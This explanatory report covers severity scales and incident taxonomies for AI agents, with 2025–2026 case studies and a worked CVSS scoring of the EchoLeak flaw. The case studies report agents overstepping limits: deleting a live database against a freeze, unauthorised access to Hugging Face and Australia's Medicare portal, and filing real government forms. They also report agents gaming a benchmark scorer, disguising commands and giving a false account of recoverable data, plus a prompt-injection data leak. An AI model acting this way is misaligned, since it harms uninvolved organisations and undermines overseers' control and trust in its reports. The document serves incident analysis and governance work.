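# Severity scales and shared reporting taxonomies for incidents involving AI agents

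## What an agent incident is and what a severity grade is for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its environment with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, buy goods and fill in forms. When an agent goes wrong, the harm can fall on people who never chose to use it, or on a business that has no dealings with its maker. Older industries with dangerous products have two instruments for such events: a severity scale, meaning a set of ordered levels with written criteria for how bad an event was, and a common form of report. AI agents have no agreed version of either. Three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, advised developers in October 2026 to set up severity scoring of their own. Their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident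 Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists severity scores among the areas for future work. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI.)

### Why an agent's failure is hard to describe

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, an investigator has only the answer to examine, but an agent has more parts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes the model, the standing instructions that the developer supplies with every use, the "scaffolding" (code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools) and the tools, such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account. A fault in any of these can cause harm, and often several faults combine. One of the paper's examples is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The agent opens a web page, follows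 the hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page was malicious, but the developer had also filtered inputs badly, and the model failed to distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's. Different people would have to fix these separate causes.

An agent's permissions matter as much as its mistakes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with passwords, tool access, untrusted content and the authority delegated to the agent. An agent that misreads "clear out the old files" does little harm if it can only read files, but with an administrator's rights the same mistake could erase a company's records. A severity grade based on the mistake alone would therefore leave out most of what matters.

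Several agents may also share one job. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which multiple agents split up a task and delegate parts of it. In such a system, there may be no single output to identify as the fault.

A 2026 case shows how an agent incident can affect an outside party. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the developer Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to complete. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department had not agreed to any test. It processed none of the applications and reported no compromise of its systems.

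### One event under different definitions

*Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop by the team at the public AI Incident Database, explains why the team chose the word "incident". The team reasoned that "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out harm that somebody intended, and that "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not name events.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, and financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards therefore include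 near misses and dangerous flaws that have not yet caused harm.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instead defines an incident as an alleged harm *or near harm* in which an AI system played a part. "Alleged" means that the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on each fact. "Near harm" means that harm was readily possible and something independent of the system prevented it. If the system's own safeguard worked as designed, there was usually no near harm.

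Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent confuses two with similar names and orders a payment of €40,000 to the wrong account. This can end in three ways. The table adds a third definition of an incident, the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which also includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

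| What happens to the payment | OECD, in Perset and Aranda | AI Incident Database, in Atherton and McGregor | *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money leaves and the firm cannot recover it | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A clerk at the bank notices the mismatch and stops it | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Incident (near miss) |
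| A spending limit in the agent's own software blocks it | Hazard | Usually not an incident | Incident (near miss) |

If in one year the firm has one payment that goes through, three that the bank stops and six that the spending limit blocks, it has had one, four or ten incidents, depending on how "incident" is defined. The agent's behavior is the same in each case, so anyone who compares two published counts without checking the definitions could easily mistake a difference in definition for a change in safety.

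The outside-intervention test is also hard to apply to agents in particular. Many firms require an employee to approve an agent's larger actions. If that employee catches the bad payment, one editor could reasonably call it an outside intervention and another a safeguard of the system, because the database's definition of an AI system includes human operators and workflows.

From here on, "incident" has the OECD's narrower sense of an event that led to harm. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. Laws use other thresholds, and the US agencies' term "control incident" applies when an agent breaks through its operator's limits, whether or not anyone is harmed.

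### Severity, risk and priority

Severity is how bad an event was, or how bad the consequences of a flaw could be, regardless of likelihood. Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. If one faulty agent loses €1,000,000 once in every 10,000 runs and another loses €200 in every second run, both lose €100 per run on average. By that measure they carry the same risk, but a single failure of the first agent is 5,000 times as severe. A firm could tolerate the second agent for a week while it looks for the bug, whereas the first might bankrupt it on the first day.

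Priority is the order in which people deal with problems. It depends partly on severity and risk, but also on whether the harm is continuing and whether anyone can stop it. An agent that is now mailing customers' addresses to the wrong recipients may have done less harm than one that wiped an archive last month, but it deserves attention first because its harm is continuing.

People also use "severity scale", "taxonomy" and "reporting schema" interchangeably, though they mean different things. The €40,000 payment might be level 2 of 5 on a severity scale. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting events by kind, cause or harm. The payment would go under financial loss in a taxonomy of harms, or under mistaken identity in a taxonomy of causes. A reporting schema is the list of fields that the firm must or may fill in, such as the date, the model, the tool, the amount and who lost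 the money. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that a database can use several taxonomies side by side, because sorting by cause and sorting by harm serve different purposes. Conflicting definitions do more damage, since legal obligations depend on them. Sidhu and colleagues also trace the differences between existing report templates to disagreement about what reports are for. Some people want enough detail to establish causes, while others want only enough to decide which events to investigate.

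### What a scale can and cannot measure

Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Averages of these grades therefore mean little. A year with one event at level 5 and four at level 1 averages 1.8. A year with four events at level 2 and one at level 1 has the same average, though hardly anyone would call the two years equally bad.

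A scale is also of little use if the grade depends on who assigns it. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent raters give the same event the same grade, corrected for chance. The correction matters because most events are minor. If two raters each call 90% of events minor and 10% serious at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters grade events in those same proportions and agree on 91% of them, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The raters must also work separately. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records in their registry of agent failures, but that person could see the first person's labels, so they report no agreement figure.

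Turning a count of incidents into a rate also requires a denominator, the amount of use. The AI Incident Database gives the example of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No comparable public usage figure exists for agents. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, real harm occurred in 54% of the records in which a fully autonomous generative system acted, and in 8% of those in which an assistant did. Because nobody knows how many runs of either kind went well, these figures cannot show that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous. The two groups of incidents also became public in different ways. Much of what is known about the less autonomous systems comes from researchers demonstrating flaws, which rarely hurts anyone.

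### What a grade is for

A severity grade can trigger a legal duty, such as notifying a regulator within a set number of days. It can also determine how quickly people respond. Sidhu and colleagues describe companies assigning severity levels so that each alert reaches the right team. Grades can also inform the public and help regulators or insurers see whether things are improving over time.

These uses of a severity grade conflict. Responders need a grade within the hour, when they know very little, and they do well to guess high, since a false alarm wastes an evening and a missed incident may do much more harm. Comparing incidents over time requires grades assigned after the facts are in, by criteria that stay the same for years. A legal duty requires a threshold clear enough that a company and its regulator would agree on which incidents meet it. If the responders' first guess also starts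 the countdown to a legal deadline, they have a reason to guess low. This last conflict seems the most serious, because it could distort the grade when it is first assigned.

Deciding what the grade should measure is also difficult. Judged by harm, the 20 visa applications belong near the bottom of any scale, and a member of the public would probably accept "minor". The same event looks much worse to someone who wants to know whether developers can keep agents inside a test, because the model went from a practice form to a live government system repeatedly over several months. NIST, NSA and CISA name both the agent's uninstructed actions and the degree of impact as factors in severity. A single number has to combine the two or leave one out. If it combines them, a reader who sees "level 3" cannot tell whether an agent escaped a test harmlessly or made a damaging mistake while following instructions.

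A single number may still work for the public. But in that case, the legal trigger should depend on stated facts, such as a death or a hospital losing its records, and responders should keep a separate alarm level that they can change as they learn more.

### One incident or a thousand

All of this assumes that people can tell where one incident stops and the next begins, which is often unclear with software. Suppose a thousand firms use the same payment agent, an update introduces a fault, and each firm loses €200. If the law requires a report of any incident that costs more than €100,000, the losses must be reported if they count as one €200,000 incident, but not if they count as a thousand separate ones. A developer could therefore split the event to avoid reporting it, or merge it to keep the annual incident count low.

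The OECD's definition covers a "series of events" because, as Perset and Aranda note, smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They give no rule for when to add them up. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this difficulty "multiplicity". It also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, long before AI agents, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one scandal or a separate incident for every family, and it is unclear when the harm began or whether it has ended.

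Database editors have found partial answers. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", an incident that involves the same system and causes as one already on record, and similar harm. Atherton and McGregor now also let editors record both a whole campaign and an event within it, if the event is worth finding on its own, but not every post or transaction. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record however many pieces it has. They acknowledge that their percentages are based on the number of records, so an event with a thousand victims counts the same as an event with one. Sidhu and colleagues still list the matter as an open problem.

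There is probably no single right way to count incidents. If one fault harms a thousand people, an engineer looking for the fault might count one incident, while a lawyer seeking refunds for them might count a thousand. The visa applications are one episode in Hoefer's account, though a State Department clerk might fairly count 20. A record could have one entry for the shared failure and list the number of deployments it affected and the total harm. A rate would then need a matching denominator, so that a thousand bad payments are divided by all the payments the agent made, not by the number of models on the market.

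However, somebody has to notice that the thousand cases are connected. Each firm in the example sees only its own missing €200. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an AI incident are often scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, none of whom can see them all. Unless each firm's report names the model and its version, whoever receives the reports has little information with which to link them.

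## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 that a scale must be able to grade

Real incidents test a severity scale better than invented payments do. Five incidents from July 2025 to October 2026 are useful for this because they differ in the agent's task, the number of agents, the people affected and the damage. They are not a representative sample. Four of the five involved OpenAI or Anthropic agents running in the companies' own training and testing, and three of those four became public only because the developer searched its old records. A shop whose purchasing agent overpays a supplier has much less reason than these developers to disclose the mistake.

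### The Replit database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress on X. By his account, he had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. On about 18 July the agent nevertheless ran a command that emptied the application's production (live) database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

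Lemkin discovered the loss the same day and made it public himself. The agent told him he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised on X within days, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

The lasting harm was some lost working time. It could easily have been worse, because a user who believed what the agent said might have given up on data that still existed. A scale therefore has to specify whether data counts as lost if its owner recovers it.

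### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can write working attacks on known software vulnerabilities. The most detailed outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

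On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks because the vulnerability involved did not allow an attack. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the automated scorer. On 11 July agents began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. METR believes they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The attack wound down on 12 July, after many of the runs had ended.

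The breach also involved companies that had no part in the test. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agents launched the attack from a sandbox (an isolated space for running code) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached only one set of its customers' assets. METR also mentions a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which METR's investigation did not cover.

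Chaos Labs' *From "Sandboxed" Evals to Production Exploits* recounts that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach before it knew which models were responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models a few days later. Both disclosures came before the end of July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR published its findings on 26 August. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that after the incident OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

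METR's account is unusually good evidence, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. This was far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says it flagged any removal that mattered to its conclusions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands. The cases METR saw were all small, but they show that investigators cannot treat an agent's log as a complete record of what the agent did.

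It is also debatable whether this was one incident or 700. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. Given that much coordination, it seems better to count one incident and record the number of agents separately.

### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs to find other organisations that its models had affected. It found that in June its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for how it handled the incident afterwards.

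*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement. The company had asked an experimental internal model to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and expected it to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files.

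OpenAI says the model did not access individual patient or client records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was slightly more guarded, saying in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out an exact timeline from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The breach took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later and had confirmed the vulnerability by 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator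 learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on 23 September and called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September.

OpenAI also got an important fact wrong in its first notice. In that email, dated 10 September, it said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone who judged the breach by the first email would have underestimated it, and an agency that knows an outsider has its credentials will want to replace them at once.

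The Medicare portal was one of four Australian sites in OpenAI's statement, and the other three are less clear-cut. At the Victorian Department of Health, for example, agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this they should have been able to reach. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. The test set includes only the Medicare portal. Separating it from the other sites is somewhat artificial, because in Information Age's timeline the same agent turned to Medicare just after trying the institute without success.

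### The visa applications and the false homicide tip

Anthropic disclosed both of the remaining incidents on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It put them in the same category, cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. However, a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) identifies the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

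In the visa case, a practice form failed to load and the model used the live State Department site instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application for a nonimmigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic's reviewers found all 20 still unprocessed, and the company told US officials in early October. Neither EconoTimes nor Anthropic reports that any real applicant had to wait longer as a result.

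The Philadelphia tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) carries the Associated Press account. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July, one of those pages was a police site for information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about one of the cases. The police learned of the tip 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

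Anthropic described the impact of all these cases as minimal and called them "significantly less severe" than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. This is a severity grade of a kind, but it comes from the company responsible and has no written criteria that an outsider could apply. The police instead emphasised "real victims, grieving families" and asked technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the White House AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorised agent behaviour and called such disclosure "not optional".

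### What makes the set hard to grade

The table gives the dates for each case. All are in 2026 except those for Replit.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone detected it | When those affected learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | About 18 July 2025 | Same day, by the user | Same day | Same day |
| Hugging Face | 11–12 July, after preparation from 8 July | July | July, before OpenAI identified its models | July; METR's findings on 26 August |
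| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email on 10 September, seen on 11 September | 23 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

A scale that counted only injuries, deaths and money would place all five incidents near the bottom, because none of the accounts reports an injury or gives a figure for financial loss. The main burden on outsiders seems to have been staff time. At Services Australia, for instance, analysts worked overnight on the portal and the government later set up a taskforce, but nobody has published a total for those hours.

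Some of the harm also stayed small for reasons unrelated to the agents or their developers. The false tip led to no further action because the recipient marked it as spam, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic stopped it. The AI Incident Database would probably count this as a near harm and the OECD as a hazard, unless the time that police spent on it counts as harm. A scale that grades only actual harm would rate a convincing false tip and an obvious one very differently, even if the agent had behaved the same way in both cases.

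The ranking is quite different if the cases are ordered by how far the agents exceeded their authority. Hundreds of agents attacked a company unrelated to their test, and acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction to leave things alone. The Philadelphia model, by contrast, was arguably following Anthropic's instructions, which were to make up tasks on random live pages and carry them out. Much of the fault there seems to lie with whoever designed the exercise. An outsider who saw only the false tip could not have known this. To judge how far an agent exceeded its authority, a grader needs its instructions and permissions, which usually only the developer or operator has.

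Lemkin had chosen to use an agent, and he could decide what to connect it to and what backups to keep. Hugging Face, Services Australia, the State Department and the Philadelphia police never agreed to take part in a test, and Modal's customer did not choose to have its sandbox involved in someone else's attack. Consent can affect the severity of an incident as well as liability for it, because people who do not know they are part of a test cannot take precautions, and the same action can then do more damage to them. Counting the outside organisations affected would at least record their involvement without requiring a moral judgement from the grader.

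Late notice raises a similar question, whether or not any law required the companies to report sooner. A delay can add to the harm, even though it doesn't change what the agent did. The weakness in the Medicare portal remained for at least 83 days after OpenAI's model used it, and anyone else could have found it during that time. OpenAI may not have detected the incident for the first 54 of those days, up to its internal record of 12 August. Another 29 days passed between that record and the email. Better monitoring could shorten the first period and faster notification the second, so a report needs both dates. In the visa case, the delay let the same thing happen again, with 19 of the 20 applications coming about three months after the first.

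## CVSS: scoring software vulnerabilities

The security industry has graded software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), since 2005. A publicly known vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, usually has an identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams around the world, owns CVSS and lets anyone use it free of charge. CVSS is an obvious model for a scale for AI agents, and a proposal called AIVSS already extends it to them.

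### Who gives the score, and on what criteria

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* calls the criteria "metrics" and divides them into three groups. Base metrics describe only the flaw itself, and their values should be the same for every user of the product and not change over time. Temporal metrics cover what does change, such as whether attack code is in circulation or the vendor has released a fix. Environmental metrics cover one organisation's circumstances, such as how much it depends on the product and what other defences it has. The vendor, or a third party acting for it, usually sets the base values. The organisation that runs the product is best placed to set the environmental values, so published scores are typically base scores.

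Scorers assume a reasonable worst case. They also assume the attacker has already found the flaw and knows how the target is normally set up, so a flaw does not score lower for being obscure.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how CVSS scoring works for an AI product. Copilot is an AI assistant that draws on a user's email and documents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaw among the vulnerabilities of AI agents. In June 2025, as Kumar and colleagues recount, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot send data to an outsider even if the recipient clicked nothing in it. The flaw's record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) holds two sets of base values, one from Microsoft and one from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of CVEs.

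| Base metric | What the scorer judges | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How near the attacker must get: over a network, from an adjacent network, through local access or by touching the device | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
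| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody other than the attacker must do something | None | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches a component under separate access control | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High | High |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | Low | None |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the system out of service | None | None |

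Scorers write these values in a shorthand called the vector string. It lists each metric's abbreviation and the first letter of its value, in the table's order, so the last four rows of Microsoft's column become `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`. FIRST's conditions of use require anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the vector with it.

### The version 3.1 formula, worked through for EchoLeak

Each value has a fixed number. A high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0. An attack over a network counts as 0.85 and one that requires physical contact as 0.2. For EchoLeak, the four exploitability numbers are 0.85 for attack vector, 0.77 for complexity, 0.85 for privileges and 0.85 for user interaction. The table shows the calculation for both sets of values.

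| Step | Formula | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined loss, L | 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568 | 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56 |
| Impact if scope is unchanged | 6.42 × L | | 3.595 |
| Impact if scope is changed | 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵ | 4.717 | |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Base score if scope is unchanged | Impact + exploitability | | 7.482, rounded up to 7.5 |
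| Base score if scope is changed | 1.08 × (impact + exploitability) | 9.293, rounded up to 9.3 | |

The score cannot exceed 10, and it is 0 whenever the impact is 0 or less. Both calculated scores match those in the record. FIRST divides the range into bands: 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak is therefore critical and the NVD's is high.

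Most of the gap comes from scope. If the NVD had agreed with Microsoft on scope alone, its score would have risen from 7.5 to 8.6. The disagreement over integrity accounts for the other 0.7 points. The record gives no reasons for either choice. Microsoft seems to have the better case on scope, because FIRST's specification treats a database as part of an application only if no other application uses it, and many programs besides Copilot use people's email and documents. The NVD's value for integrity seems more natural, because the record describes a leak of information and mentions no altered data, though Microsoft may know something that the record leaves out. Accepting both arguments would give a score of 8.6, which neither body published.

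Microsoft and the NVD both chose "none" for user interaction, but that value is also open to dispute. Kumar and colleagues point out that Copilot retrieved the data while the user was asking it something. FIRST's test is whether a user must take some action before an attack can succeed, and asking Copilot a question is arguably such an action. Changing that value alone lowers Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. Careful scorers could therefore rate the same flaw medium, high or critical.

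Microsoft's full vector also includes temporal values for the lack of known attack code (0.91), an official fix (0.95) and confirmed details (1). Multiplying 9.3 by these gives 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. The flaw's severity was therefore only "high" by Microsoft's own values once a fix existed, but the record still leads with the critical base score.

### Objections to the formula

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that FIRST had justified the formula neither formally nor empirically. Its inputs are ordered categories, such as none, low and high. The formula assigns 0.56 to a high loss and 0.22 to a low one, but nothing establishes that a high loss is about two and a half times as bad. Multiplying and adding such numbers gives a precise result without a clear meaning. Two of the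 five, Art Manion and Deana Shick, also appear in FIRST's list of contributors to version 3.1.

The fifteenth power in the impact formula illustrates their point. The term containing it subtracts less than 0.004 points for EchoLeak, but about 0.6 when all three losses are high. FIRST's specification gives no reason for the curve's shape. According to the specification, the working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands and then, with the firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula to fit them.

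The fit is also deliberately loose. The 2,592 possible combinations of base values share only 101 possible scores, and the group accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended band. In FIRST's example, a combination that its experts considered high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak is at the top of that range, so its "critical" label could be a product of the loose fit.

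NIST (2022) tested how closely the formula matches the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS, and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that the odd arithmetic does roughly what its makers intended. It doesn't show that the experts' opinions track real damage, which would require comparing scores with what happened after attacks.

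### Version 4.0: ranked groups instead of a formula

FIRST abandoned the formula in version 4.0, released on 1 November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes what replaced it. The working group started with every combination of base, threat and environmental values, about 15 million in all, and sorted them by five features:

- how easily an attacker can reach the flaw (three levels)
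- whether the attack needs special conditions or must get around defences (two levels)
- how much damage the vulnerable system suffers, and how much its owner needs what is lost (five levels)
- how much damage other systems suffer (three levels)
- whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published attack code (three levels)

Multiplying the levels gives 270 groups. Experts compared vectors from different groups, and the working group used their answers to rank all 270 from least to most severe. Experts also set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, aiming to keep the bands compatible with version 3. Finally, the working group fitted the ranked groups into the scores available in each band.

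A scorer, or more likely an online calculator, looks up the group's score. The worst vector in the group gets that score, and milder ones get slightly less. Suppose the worst vector scores 8.0, and a flaw lies halfway between the group's worst and mildest cases on one feature. The next group down on that feature scores 1.2 points less, so the deduction is half of that, 0.6. Suppose also that the flaw is as bad as the worst vector on the only other feature that has a lower group, so the deduction there is 0. The mean of the two deductions is 0.3, so the flaw scores 7.7. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so small score differences within a group mean very little.

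This addresses the objection to multiplying categories more directly than NIST's test did, because the scores now start from comparisons that people made. The scale is still ordinal, so averaging the scores is still misleading.

The base metrics changed too. Scope, which Microsoft and the NVD scored differently for EchoLeak, is gone. Scorers instead record losses to the vulnerable system and to any "subsequent" system separately, which would at least have required both bodies to state which systems they thought were harmed. User interaction now has three values: none, passive and active. "Passive" covers limited, involuntary actions, such as opening a web page that an attacker has altered. It seems to suit EchoLeak better than either of the old values, because the victim only had to use Copilot normally.

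Beyond the base metrics, version 4.0 has three further groups:

| Group | Who supplies it | What it covers | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The organisation using the product | Whether attacks have happened, or attack code is public | Lowers it if there are no known attacks |
| Environmental | The organisation using the product | Local defences, the importance of the system and possible injury to people | Can raise or lower it |
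| Supplemental | The vendor or another assessor, if they wish | Safety, ease of automating an attack, recovery, the concentration of valuable resources, the effort needed to respond and the vendor's own view of urgency | None |

Any threat or environmental metric that the scorer leaves blank counts as the worst case, so an organisation that fills in none of them gets the highest version of the score. FIRST also introduced labels that show which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B uses only base metrics, while CVSS-BTE also uses threat and environmental ones.

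The safety entries, an important addition for a field that began with data and networks, let an organisation raise the score if an attack could predictably cause at least one major injury. But the specification excludes monetary losses and the number of affected customers from CVSS, and both would matter a good deal in grading an agent that pays suppliers.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retired "report confidence", a temporal metric for how well established the details of a flaw were, according to its list of changes. The metric's removal may matter for incident reports because early accounts of agent incidents can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal was. A similar field would show readers that a grade is provisional.

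### What CVSS got right

The EchoLeak disagreement in some ways shows a strength of CVSS, because anyone can compare the two vectors, find the two metrics on which they differ and check them against published definitions. Outsiders could not similarly check Anthropic's description of its form submissions as "significantly less severe" than earlier incidents.

Sophos, a security company, calls CVSS the de facto standard for expressing the severity of vulnerabilities. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, published version 3.0 as a formal Recommendation, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) now supports version 4.0. Free use, a public specification and independence from any one vendor probably all helped CVSS spread. Its place in the NVD may have mattered as much as its design, because buyers and security tools could find scores for thousands of unrelated products in one catalogue.

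### Do scorers agree?

FIRST intends a CVSS score to be the same whoever assigns it. Julia Wunder and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), an online survey of 196 people who use CVSS. Participants chose different values for particular metrics even on very common types of flaw, including the top three in a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants assessed the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

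The follow-up result is more worrying because participants disagreed with their own earlier judgement, not with people who may know different things or work in different industries. The 68% figure isn't corrected for chance agreement and doesn't show how far the ratings moved. Vendors may also be more consistent, because they can inspect their own code and the survey participants could not. Most participants knew about the problems with CVSS and still found it useful. That is understandable, because an imprecise score can still separate a trivial flaw from a disastrous one, though it is less useful when a deadline depends on the difference between 8.9 and 9.0.

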